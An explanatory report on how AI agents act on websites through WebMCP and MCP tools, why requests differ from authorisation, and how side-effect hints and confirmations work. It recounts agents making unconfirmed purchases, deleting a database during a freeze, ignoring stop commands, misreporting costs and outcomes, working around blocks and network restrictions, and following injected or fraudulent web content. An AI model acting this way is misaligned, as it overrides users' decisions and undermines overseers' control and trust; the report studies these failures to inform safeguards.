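# Confirming consequential actions by AI agents: side-effect hints, user approval and the limits of what a site declares

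## How agents act on websites, and which actions are consequential

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions on a user's behalf. For example, an agent asked about flights to Lisbon may book one, while a chatbot would only answer the question. The agent runs inside a client, a program such as a browser or desktop app that passes the agent's actions to the outside world.

A side effect is any change that an agent's action makes outside the agent, such as a new order, a sent message or a deleted file. Most side effects, such as re-sorting a list of shoes, matter too little for users to want to approve them. Consequential actions are those whose side effects cost money, are hard to undo or affect other people. Two safeguards are meant to keep an agent from taking these actions without its user's approval. A site can attach hints to the functions it offers, which are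 labels that state what kind of side effects each function has. The client can also add a confirmation step, which pauses before the action so that the user can approve or refuse it. Both safeguards depend on what information reaches the agent, the client and the user at the moment of action, so this section first explains how agents act on websites.

### Operating the page, or calling a tool

An agent can use a website as a person does, by simulating clicks, scrolling and typing. *WebMCP* (Walderman, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by Microsoft and Google engineers, calls this "actuation". The agent reads the page, picks an element, issues a command and reads the page again to find out what happened.

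*Build agent-friendly websites*, written by Kulikowski and More for web developers, describes three ways an agent can read a page. The agent can look at a screenshot with a vision model. It can parse the HTML, the code behind the page. Or it can use the accessibility tree, a stripped-down list of the page's buttons, fields and labels that browsers already produce for screen readers. Current agents combine these methods because each leaves gaps. For example, a screenshot may show where a button is without indicating what it will do.

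Browser agents act through a few generic commands. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a common design in which one layer reads the page and another executes commands such as click, type and navigate. "Click" is the same command whether the button opens a size chart or charges a credit card, so the agent has to infer the difference from the page. InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* notes that a shifted layout or a late-loading advertisement can also break the whole sequence of commands.

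Alternatively, an agent can call a tool, which is a function with a name, a description and defined inputs that a site or server offers to agents. For example, the agent can supply a date directly instead of looking for the date picker on a page. Anthropic developed the best-known standard for this, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which servers offer tools to AI applications. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the language model in MCP determines when and how to call a tool, and the server executes it.

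WebMCP lets an ordinary web page offer tools to an agent through the browser. It is still a proposal. The specification, *WebMCP*, has editors from Microsoft and Google and comes from the Web Machine Learning Community Group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, but it is neither a W3C standard nor on the W3C standards track. Chrome has offered it since version 149 as an origin trial, in which sites sign up to try an experimental feature on real visitors. Farolino (2026), who works on the draft, reported in August that W3C's architecture reviewers repeatedly asked why anyone should build a separate route into a site's code when richer HTML might help agents do everything through the visible page.

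### One tool call, from the page to the server

Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP and AI agents* uses a tool for booking a consultation as an example.

When the page loads, its JavaScript registers a tool with the browser. The registration contains the tool's name, "bookSlot", and a one-line description of what it does, which is to reserve a 30-minute consultation. It also contains a schema, which is a formal list of inputs (date, time, name and email, all required), and the function the browser runs when an agent calls the tool. A site that already has a suitable HTML form can add a few attributes to the form instead.

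Under the group's draft, the browser then rejects the registration if another tool on the page already has the same name, if the name is longer than 128 characters or contains unusual characters, if the description is empty, or if the schema cannot be converted to text. It does not check what the function does, so a page could successfully register "bookSlot" with a function that cancels every appointment the user has.

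Next the agent has to find out that the tool exists. A browser's built-in agent learns this from the browser, without running code on the page. The browser prepares a snapshot, which a later text of the Web Machine Learning Community Group draft calls an observation. It contains the page's tools and often a screenshot, and the browser passes the tools to the agent in whatever format the browser's makers prefer. Agents that run in the page can request the list of tools directly. In Chrome's version, documented in *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026), each entry in the list holds the tool's name, description, input schema, origin and hints, but not the function.

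The language model matches the user's request to the description and fills in the date (31 July), the time (14:00), the user's name (Jerry Jones) and his email address. The browser runs the function inside the page. In Chrome's example, the function's single line forwards these four values to the site's own booking service, which books the appointment on the site's server. The function returns a result, and the agent reads it.

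That result is also text that the site's developer wrote, so the agent depends on the site's wording both for what a tool will do and for what it did. Klepper and Beaufort's sample tool for booking flights has only a comment inviting developers to add the booking code, followed by a line that returns a message that the passengers are booked. If a developer used the sample unchanged, the tool would book nothing and report success every time.

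### Whose login the action uses

MCP and WebMCP tools look nearly identical. Brosset (2026), who works on Microsoft's Edge browser, splits MCP into three layers: the tools and other things on offer, the rules by which client and server talk, and the transport of messages. WebMCP covers only the first, and the browser takes care of the rest. For the question of who approved what, though, the differences that count are the ones Klepper and Kulikowski (2026), in *When to use WebMCP and MCP*, set out:

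| | MCP | WebMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | On a server | In the open web page |
| When tools are available | As long as the server is up | Only while the page is open |
| How the agent finds them | The user or the app adds the server | The page registers them when it likes |
| Whose login applies | The server's own credentials | The user's current session |

The last two rows matter most here. Someone has to choose to connect an MCP server, but WebMCP tools come with the page, so a user who follows a link to a shop makes the shop's tools available to the agent without choosing to.

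The tool then runs in the user's session. When a person logs in to a site, the site gives the browser a credential, typically a cookie, which the browser attaches to every later request. In its security guidance for agent developers, Chrome for Developers (2026) warns that an agent in the browser can work inside this authenticated session. In *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, his slides for the W3C, Victor Huang of Microsoft (2025) also assumes that agents can inherit the user's identity from the browser. He writes that they may also have the user's browsing history and payment details, and that they can carry context from one website to another.

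An order from the agent therefore reaches the site's server from the user's own browser, with the user's credentials, and charges the user's saved card. The credentials prove whose account it is, but not whether the owner decided to place the order. The same is true when the agent operates the page, since a simulated click on a page where the user has logged in sends the same request as a real one.

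Websites have long relied on users' restraint, perhaps more than their owners realise. InfoQ describes cases in which a user can open a page but should not, under company rules, take an action it allows. People mostly follow such rules, so nobody notices that the site doesn't enforce them, but an agent with the same login may not follow them.

Walderman and colleagues state that an agent can still read and operate the page itself when a site offers tools, so a shop that carefully labels its checkout tool still has a checkout button that the agent can click. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) describes the boundary between the two methods as increasingly fluid. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, for instance, uses MCP to interact with the browser, and so reaches ordinary pages through tool calls. A safeguard that covers only tools or only clicks therefore misses part of what an agent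 can do on a site.

### A request is not an authorisation

From here on, authorisation means the user's informed agreement to a specific action, with specific details, at a specific time. The user's initial request to the agent almost never meets this definition.

In an example from Walderman and colleagues' proposal, a user asks an agent for dress options for a summer wedding, in red or orange, with short sleeves or none. The agent searches, and the user then takes over again to browse the results. The user's request authorizes a search but not a purchase, even if the search finds a single perfect dress in the right size, because the user has not yet seen the dress, the price or the returns policy, and may be asking other shops for the same thing.

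Even a more explicit request can fall short of authorising a purchase. In another of the proposal's examples, a woman called Jen has designed a flyer for a yard sale, and her agent offers to have it printed. She tells it to print ten copies. The tool's inputs are the number of copies, the paper size and the finish, and no one has mentioned the price. The agent prepares the order and the site opens its checkout page, where Jen reviews the order and authorises it by clicking the button herself.

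The details of an action also accumulate over several turns. In Chrome's tutorial *Build your user's agentic workflows with WebMCP tools*, a business traveller needs a flight to New York next Tuesday. The agent asks for the return day, which is Friday, and then looks up the traveller's stored profile, which includes a preferred airline and ticket class. By the time the agent can book a flight, some details have come from the traveller, some from the profile and some, such as the fare, from the airline. Approval given in the first message cannot cover the details added later.

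If someone tells an agent to buy a particular book, new, from a particular shop, for at most twelve euros, they have already agreed to nearly everything that matters, and a further prompt adds little. Users can authorise an action early if they also give the details early. Most requests are vaguer than that, largely because people use agents to avoid working out the details themselves.

### The finalizeCart problem

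Huang's slides, dated 10 November 2025, give a simple example of how an agent's request can differ from the action it triggers. A shopping site offers agents a tool named "finalizeCart", but the name doesn't make clear whether calling it shows the cart for review or completes the purchase.

Either reading is reasonable. Suppose the user only wanted to review the final cart, and the agent picks the tool whose name seems to fit. If that tool actually completes the purchase, the server receives a well-formed order from a logged-in customer with a saved card, and it ships the goods without any component having malfunctioned.

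The user wanted to view a cart, but their card was charged. Huang calls the result a "tri-party ambiguity", and asks whether the agent is accountable for failing to infer the correct meaning, or whether the site should have given its tools unambiguous names and descriptions and tested them with different browser agents and in different languages. The site may answer that its tool did what its developers intended and that the agent misread it. Neither question on Huang's slide is addressed to the user.

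According to a note on the slide, this is not really a security concern. That is right in the narrow sense that there is no attacker. A dishonest site could choose such a name on purpose, but the example is useful because it shows the part of the problem that would remain if every website were honest.

The draft also requires each tool to have a description, and one like "submits the order and charges the saved card" would make the consequences clear if developers reliably wrote such descriptions. The description of the tool in Jen's story is "Orders the current design for printing", with shipping to the user, but when the agent calls the tool, the site only prepares an order and opens the checkout page. Read literally, this description overstates what the tool does, which is harmless because an agent that believed it would have been too careful. In the finalizeCart case, the text understates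 what the tool does. An agent that has only the text cannot tell which kind of error it is dealing with.

### What makes an action consequential

A wrong guess wastes a second of the user's time if the tool only displays the cart, but the user pays for everything in the cart if the tool buys it. People tend to describe that difference with one word, such as "risky" or "sensitive", but it involves several properties that do not always occur together.

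An action is most obviously consequential when it costs money. Booking a trip and transferring money are the standard examples in the security advice that Chrome for Developers (2026) gives to sites that offer tools.

An action can also be consequential because it is irreversible, even if it costs no money and destroys nothing. At a WebMCP group meeting recorded in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), one participant contrasted drafting an email, which can be undone, with sending it, which cannot.

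Destroying data is often different from taking an action that can't be undone. Emptying a folder of photographs destroys data, but the owner can recover them if the service keeps deleted files for a month. Sending an email that can't be recalled is irreversible, even though it leaves all the sender's files intact.

An action can also be visible to others. The same meeting discussed a calendar invitation sent to other people, and somebody suggested "noticeable by other people" as a possible label. The invitation costs no money and deletes no data, and the sender can cancel it with a click, but by then colleagues have received it, and cancelling sends them a second message. Whether that matters depends on who receives the messages, for example two teammates or the board.

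Disclosure of data is the property that people most easily miss, because an action can disclose data without changing anything. Huang gives the example of a harmless dress search that takes a size and a price, and a variant that also asks for the user's age, location and whether she is pregnant. An agent with access to personal information might fill in every field. The shop would then learn that a customer is pregnant, even though the search changes no record and buys nothing, and the site could truthfully describe it as read-only.

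Adding an item to a shopping cart is at the other end. It is a real side effect but has essentially none of these properties, as a participant in the W3C meeting pointed out in response to the view that everything on the web reaches the outside world. In a demonstration shop, one of OpenAI's *Showcase projects*, an agent fills a cart through WebMCP while the user browses and reviews the same items. Few people would want a prompt for each item added, but most would want one before checkout. The group drafting WebMCP has argued at length over which of these properties a hint should name to distinguish the two kinds of action.

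### A taxonomy of impacts

*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple and the University of Washington, presents a taxonomy of the effects that actions in mobile apps have on the world. It defines an action as the whole sequence of taps and swipes leading to a final execution, such as pressing a submit button. This definition suits agents well because the steps in a purchase are harmless until the last one, which places the order.

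The team started from its own draft with five headings, including the user's intent, reversibility and how often people perform the action. It then ran four one-hour workshops with 12 experts on language models, AI safety and interface understanding, all from one large technology company. The team asked them to imagine a voice assistant acting for them while their hands and eyes were busy, and to say which actions would need their explicit confirmation. The experts reworked the draft considerably, adding effects on other people, which it had left out. They also found that three grades of reversibility were too few, since a messaging app may let a sender retract a message for only two minutes. The final version has ten general categories, divided into 35 specific ones by the paper's count.

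| General category | What it distinguishes | An example |
|---|---|---|
| User intent | Looking something up, buying, communicating, changing settings, navigating | Buying an item from an online shop |
| Impact on the interface | What changes on the screen | Switching to dark mode |
| Impact on the user | Changes to knowledge, assets, habits or privacy | Giving an app access to location data |
| Impact on other users | Sharing, other people's privacy, what they think of the user | Passing on a contact's details without consent |
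| Reversibility | One step, several steps, a time limit, dependence on the stage, outside help | Cancelling an order before or after it ships |
| Rollback effects | Whether undoing leaves traces | A reverted edit that stays in a document's history |
| Idempotency | What happens on a repeat | Pressing "Save" twice |
| Statefulness | Dependence on circumstances | A bank login from abroad that triggers extra checks |
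| Execution verification | Whether the user can tell that it worked | Turning off garden sprinklers by phone |
| Impact scope | When the effect appears | A screenshot of card details that stays on the phone |

Some of these categories matter directly for agents but are easy to miss when considering only cost and irreversibility. Idempotency is one of them. If an agent calls finalizeCart, receives no response and tries again, it may order everything twice unless the shop's server recognises the repeat. The stages of reversibility are another. A mistaken order is easy to undo within the hour, but a week later the user has to send back a parcel, so the harm depends on how soon the user notices the mistake.

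Zhang and colleagues applied the scheme to ordinary apps by having 15 participants record actions they would be uncomfortable leaving to an agent. Of the 250 recordings, 209 were usable. Trained annotators rated each action's impact as minimal if the agent could go ahead without asking, moderate if they would want to confirm it or see a summary first, and significant if they would want to step in personally. They rated 49.3 per cent of the actions moderate and 23.9 per cent significant. In samples from two existing collections of app tasks, MoTIF and AndroidControl, they rated only 1.86 and 7.80 per cent, respectively, moderate or higher. An agent can therefore do well on either collection while encountering few actions that people would want to approve.

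Two annotators who rated the same action gave it the same overall impact level 95.0 per cent of the time, but they agreed on its reversibility only 55.5 per cent of the time and on the user's intent 51.6 per cent. These are raw percentages, which run high when most answers are alike, and annotators could give several answers on intent, which makes an exact match harder. Even so, the gap is wide. People seem to know fairly well whether they would want an agent to ask them first, but they seem much less sure whether the action can be undone. A site's developer has to decide that sort of question before labelling a tool.

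## How an agent comes to act without authorisation

An agent can come to act without the user's authorisation by five routes. The request may leave a decision open, or the agent may misread the page, exceed a limit, lose an instruction to wait, or take instructions from a web page instead of the user. Each route needs its own safeguard. A clearer tool description, for example, does not help an agent that has lost the instruction to wait. Some of the cases below probably involve more than one route.

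### The agent fills a gap in the request

In 2025 Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post tried Operator, an OpenAI agent that works in its own web browser. In an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, he describes asking it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and logged it in to his grocery delivery services. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order, and Fowler told it it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart instead. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

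Operator bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. With $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, $3 for priority, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag, the total was $31.43. *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives the same total.

Fowler had approved a search but not a purchase, and his request didn't say where the search should stop. Shops often add fees late, so an agent may have to go through most of a checkout to find out what eggs cost with delivery. Fowler had already allowed Operator to fill a cart on Mercato for that purpose. He could not establish why it then placed the order. Even a generous reading of his request doesn't cover the order, since someone looking for the cheapest eggs would be unlikely to pay extra for priority.

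OpenAI said at Operator's launch that it had trained the agent to hand control to the user for logins and payment details, and the company's rules also required a confirmation before any purchase. But Fowler's card was already saved in his grocery accounts, so Operator could pay without asking him for payment details. Logging in had given Operator access to the card, which he says he didn't think about at the time. The confirmation was the only safeguard left, and it never appeared. OpenAI told him that Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and that the company was working on stricter requirements.

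Operator also understated the total afterwards, reporting $19.68, about two thirds of the real cost, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees. Without the alert from his card company, Fowler would have learned about the purchase from that incorrect report.

### The agent misreads the page

In the finalizeCart example, the user approves one action and the site carries out another. Fowler's article describes a near miss of this kind. He was paying Comcast, his internet provider, $68 a month, and he asked Operator to look for a cheaper plan in his account. It reported one for $13 a month. When he looked at the browser window, he saw that Operator had missed a minus sign and that the page showed "-$13", meaning $13 less than his current plan.

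No harm followed, because Fowler had asked only for information and checked the answer. When he asked for the full price with taxes and fees, Operator got it right and found that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. On these figures, the plan would eventually have cost more than the one he had. But if he had told Operator to switch him to any plan under $20, the misread price would have met his condition, and he would have had a new contract at around $55 a month.

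An agent can also read a button correctly and still get the consequence wrong. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) presents a formal model in which the consequence depends on both the action and the current state of the page, including selected options, saved settings and the stage the process has reached. An action is "task-valid" if it is consistent with completing the user's task, and a consequence is unauthorised if it includes any outcome that the task does not support. A task-valid action can therefore have an unauthorised consequence.

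Suppose a user asks an agent for a train ticket, and the booking page has already ticked a box for travel insurance. Pressing "Pay" is the right way to buy the ticket, but it also buys the insurance. Veer, the paper's proposed defence, compares each action's likely consequence with what the task authorises. If the page's state would add something unauthorised, Veer first changes that state, in this case by unticking the box, and then checks the live page as the agent proceeds. Veer has to infer the state from what it can observe, so it would presumably miss a charge that the server adds without displaying it.

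Dark patterns are interface designs that work against a user's intentions. *SusBench* (2025) tested how well five computer-use agents, which operate a screen by mouse and keyboard as a person would, avoid these patterns on live websites. The test is also designed for human users, because people overlook dark patterns in real use too, even ones that seem obvious once pointed out. A user who takes over at the checkout may therefore miss the same ticked box as the agent.

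Long tasks give an agent more chances to misread something. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, as saying that a system with 95 per cent accuracy on single steps becomes "chaotic" over twenty. If the errors are independent, the chance of twenty correct steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so nearly two thirds of such tasks would contain at least one mistake. Most of these mistakes would be harmless, such as opening the wrong tab, but some would happen at the checkout and could lead to a purchase the user did not authorise.

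### The agent goes past its limits

Fowler never told Operator not to buy anything, but Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, did set his agent an explicit limit. In July 2025 he was building an application with an AI agent from Replit and had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The project was also under a "code and action freeze", meaning that nobody was to alter the live system. The agent still deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reports that it held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

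Lemkin recovered the data manually, so the lasting damage was smaller than these numbers suggest. The agent had told him that a rollback would not work. It had also produced messages "admitting" that it had panicked and violated his instructions, which many accounts presented as a confession. These messages are weak evidence of why it deleted the data, because a language model generates an account of its own behaviour in the same way as any other text, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

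Lemkin had refused permission in advance, but only through text instructions to the agent. The command succeeded because nothing in the database enforced the freeze. Masad's fixes addressed that weakness. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode. The separation and the planning mode limit what the agent can do, however it interprets an instruction.

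Models also differ in how well they keep to limits, and OpenAI has treated this as a reason not to release one. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the company did so because, in internal tests, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking the user's permission, used external tools when it was unsafe, and did not accurately tell users what it had done. OpenAI calls the problem of staying within permitted limits "scope authorization".

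The same model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", in which a model stops before finishing the job. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*, Jain described this as a trade-off, because the company wants a model that respects boundaries but keeps working when a task gets hard. A useful agent that can't find a file in one folder looks in another. But if someone has denied it access to the file, looking for a copy elsewhere means working around that person's decision. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks encourages it to keep looking in both cases.

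OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports three tests of this behaviour on GPT-6 Astra, which the company released, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are for each model's highest reasoning setting.

| Situation | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has just blocked a command as unsafe | Trying a similar command, or bypassing the check | 5% | 0% |
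| A workplace system shows a warning or denies access | Looking for another way to do the same thing | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard security exercise has a tempting shortcut planted in the test equipment | Mounting a substantial attack on the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra finished training, so the model can't have learned these particular cases. OpenAI ran them without the additional safeguards in its products, and the warnings mostly concerned low-stakes matters. Still, Astra worked around a warning in roughly one run in five.

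Sol's failure rate was also far lower after a block than after a warning. The block message included an instruction to avoid similar actions, while an ordinary access error typically shows only that one attempt failed. The tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a refusal probably works better if it states what else is forbidden.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises before its release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. In some runs, the model identified an action as out of scope in its reasoning but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard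 safeguards and noted that the model may have recognised the simulation.

Astra kept to its limits better than Sol in OpenAI's tests and worse in the institute's. Both results can be right, because a model may respect limits in one kind of work and ignore them in another, so a good record on office tasks is limited evidence about what the model will do with a saved credit card. OpenAI similarly warns that zero attacks on the planted shortcut doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

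### The instruction to ask disappears

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting messages without asking.

Yue's explanation was "compaction". A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which includes the user's instructions, the conversation so far and everything the agent's tools have returned, such as the contents of emails. When the window fills up, the program that runs the agent has to make room, and compaction does this by replacing older material with a summary. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she reported that her original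 instruction was lost as a result. If the summary kept the goal of clearing the inbox but dropped the condition of asking first, that would explain what the agent did next. Chrome for Developers warns agent developers of the same weakness and recommends that agents reject any tool response over a set length.

Willison (2026), a software developer who reposted Yue's account on his weblog, describes her screenshots. The agent ran commands to move every message older than 15 February to the trash unless it was on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, and then to stop again in capital letters. The agent carried on, and she couldn't halt it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer.

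Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman reports that it deleted the user's entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails. The commands visible in the screenshots moved messages to the trash, where email services usually keep them for a while, so the user may have lost little permanently.

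The cause is also not fully settled. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later reply in which Yue says she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her messages telling it to stop, since those were the newest text in the conversation. One guess is that it was working through a batch of commands and didn't read new messages until the batch ended.

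Yue's request for confirmation existed only as a sentence in the agent's context, and nothing outside the model held back a delete command until she approved it. If the client had enforced the pause, it would have stopped the command even after the sentence was lost. Her weeks of testing couldn't reveal the problem because the test inbox was too small to fill the context window. She called it a "rookie mistake", though many careful people would try an agent on a small inbox first and be reassured by the result.

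A developer can be slow to stop an agent even with monitoring in place. Mint reports that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was meant to work offline got around its network restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

### The page redirects the agent, or the site is fraudulent

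In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. This is possible because a language model receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text, and has to work out from the text itself which parts to obey. Developers can train it to do this better, but its behaviour remains probabilistic, and Chrome for Developers concludes that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model.

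With WebMCP, malicious instructions can reach an agent in two ways. A malicious site can put them in a tool's name, description or parameters. They can also arrive in a tool's output, even when the site is honest. For example, a shop's tool for fetching product reviews returns whatever customers wrote, and one of those customers may be an attacker. Even if the shop checks its own code thoroughly, the tool can still pass the attacker's instructions to an agent that is logged in as the user.

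In this route, the agent acts entirely without the user's approval. The user approved one task, but the agent is carrying out another on behalf of someone the user has never heard of. This can happen even when the user's request was precise and every tool does exactly what its description says.

Recent models resist these attacks much better than their predecessors. OpenAI reports that, on an internal test, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood indirect injection 96.23 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 99.79 per cent, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent. The security company Gray Swan tested both models on 1,810 selected attacks. It estimated that the chance of at least one of 15 attempts succeeding in a given scenario was 27.0 per cent for Sol and 8.5 per cent for Astra with its safeguards on, about a threefold improvement.

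The two tests used different attacks, so their figures can't be compared directly. The chance of success over repeated attempts is the more useful measure of risk on the open web, because an attacker can reword the attack and try again with almost no effort, and can leave the same text on many pages for many agents to find.

A fraudulent site can exploit an agent without injecting instructions if the agent trusts the site. In 2025 Guardio, a company that sells protection against online scams, tested Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, for *Scamlexity*. Its researchers used an AI website builder to create a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. Comet put the watch in the cart, filled in the saved address and card details, and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation.

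In other runs, Comet refused because something looked suspicious, or it asked the user to finish the checkout. Guardio doesn't say how many runs ended each way, so the test shows that the failure was possible but not how common it was. The failure cost nothing because the researchers owned the shop.

The user in this test asked for a purchase, but authorisation also covers the details of an action, including who gets the money. The user told Comet only to buy a watch, which left it to judge whether the seller was genuine. A person might have noticed signs that the shop was not Walmart, but Comet's task did not include checking for them.

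Guardio also sent a fake email from a bank, with a link to a real phishing page, which imitated a login form to steal passwords. Comet marked the email as a task and opened the link. It then prompted the user to enter their login details and helped to fill in the form. The user took part before the harm was done, but only after the agent had skipped past the sender's odd address and the link, the two things most likely to have raised suspicion. A user who types a password at that point has approved the step without the information needed to authorise it.

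### How often agents act without consent in tests

Incidents like these reach the news because they are striking, so they are weak evidence of how often agents act without consent. Researchers have tried to measure that with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring them. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) gives agents 375 tasks in three business applications: GitLab for software projects, the back office of an online shop, and SuiteCRM for customer records. It attaches 3,057 rules to these tasks, in six categories. The consent category requires an agent to ask before an irreversible operation, such as deleting a customer's record. The others cover staying within authorised areas, not inventing data, putting the organisation's rules above the user's wishes, resisting attacks and handling errors openly.

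Under a metric called completion under policy, an agent scores 1 for a task if it completes the task without breaking any rules, and 0 otherwise. When the rules require approval to delete a record, an agent that deletes the right record without asking scores 0, as does one that keeps asking and never deletes it.

The three open agents in the study completed 24.3 per cent of tasks on average, but only 15.0 per cent without breaking a rule. They therefore broke at least one rule in about 38 per cent of the tasks they completed.

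This 38 per cent counts breaches in all six categories, not only acting without consent. Consent rules are among the most numerous in the benchmark because they are easy to attach to any critical click, so the agents had many chances to break them. The agents were also weak by current standards, completing only a quarter of their tasks, and newer ones may behave quite differently. The decline in performance as rules accumulated may be a more durable finding. Completion under policy was 18.2 per cent with one rule and 7.1 per cent with five or more. Tasks with many rules may simply be harder, but the result is also consistent with agents being more likely to miss an instruction to ask first when it is one of many.

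*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) examines harm that follows from innocent instructions. It tests computer-use agents on an Ubuntu desktop and counts a task as attempted if the agent goes ahead without explicitly refusing in at least one of three runs. The resulting score shows whether an agent will ever take an action, but it overstates how often a user would see it happen. An agent that went ahead a fifth of the time would count as attempting about 49 per cent of tasks, because the chance that it refuses three times in a row is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent.

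Much of the evidence on the newest models comes from their developers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in realistic browsing and workplace tests. This comparison with the company's earlier model shows improvement, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk is small.

*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) offers some evidence that an agent can be more cautious without interrupting its user more often. It tests personal agents that have to act for a user through a platform with different interests, and it separates the questions an agent must ask from those it should not ask. Among 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the ones that acted most faithfully for the user were also the least intrusive. This may partly reflect general ability, as a more capable model is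 probably better both at following rules and at recognising when a question is unnecessary.

The models had most trouble with the platform's requests for data and the user's own rules about consent, and less with how the platform ranked its options. Giving them a checklist or a firewall closed only a small part of the gap between them and a simple rule-based agent. However, the benchmark's users and platforms are synthetic, and a rule-based program has an advantage when someone has already written the rules. Such a program could have held back Yue's deletions or enforced Lemkin's freeze, since both had stated a clear condition. Fowler's request for cheap eggs contained no such condition, so a program could have protected him only if someone had already decided that every purchase needs approval.

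## Side-effect hints and how clients are meant to use them

A client can require approval for every purchase only if it can tell which actions are purchases. Hints are meant to supply that information in a form that the client's ordinary code can read before it allows a call. Because this check does not need the language model, it can still work after the model has lost an instruction or accepted one from an attacker.

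### MCP's four hints

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had four behavioural hints since its revision of 26 March 2025. Each is a true-or-false value that a provider can omit. A year later, the MCP project published a review of how the hints work in practice, with an example of client behaviour for each.

| Hint | Question it answers | Value if omitted | What a client can do |
|---|---|---|---|
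| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | false | If true, skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | true | If true, show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same inputs? | false | If true, try again after a failure |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with an open-ended set of outside parties? | true | If true, check the output for untrusted content |

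Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up old files. A tool that lists files is read-only, so the client can run it without asking. A tool that deletes files is destructive, so the client pauses and shows the user which files would be deleted. The idempotent hint matters when a call times out and may or may not have worked. The client can safely retry a call that sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, but retrying one that raises it by two degrees could raise it by four.

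These three hints mostly help a client decide what to do before a call. The open-world hint also matters afterwards, because a tool that reaches outside parties may bring back text that one of them wrote. Depending on the installation, "outside" might mean beyond the user's computer or beyond a company's network. The project advises treating whatever counts as external for a given tool as possibly untrusted.

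A client could also use the open-world hint across a whole session, by blocking open-world tools once the session has touched private data. This rule addresses what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", a combination of three abilities that lets an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Researchers demonstrated such an attack with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. The client has to consider the whole session because the danger of a tool, such as one for searching email, depends on which other tools the agent has.

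### Why a missing hint counts as a risk

If a tool has no hints, an MCP client should assume that it changes things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with external entities. The client should therefore treat a weather lookup without hints the same way as a tool that erases a database.

The defaults are cautious because one mistake can do much more harm than the other. If the client wrongly treats the weather lookup as dangerous, the user has to click once more, but if it wrongly treats the database tool as harmless, the user may lose the database. The project made hints optional so that developers could offer tools with little effort, and with cautious defaults, clients don't assume that every unlabelled tool is safe. The defaults also give developers a reason to add hints, since an accurate label on the weather lookup removes the prompt.

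With these defaults, a provider that changes a hint can only make a client less cautious. It does so by setting readOnlyHint or idempotentHint to true, or destructiveHint or openWorldHint to false. The provider's honesty is therefore important, and *Class ToolAnnotations*, in Model Context Protocol's developer documentation, warns clients never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from untrusted servers.

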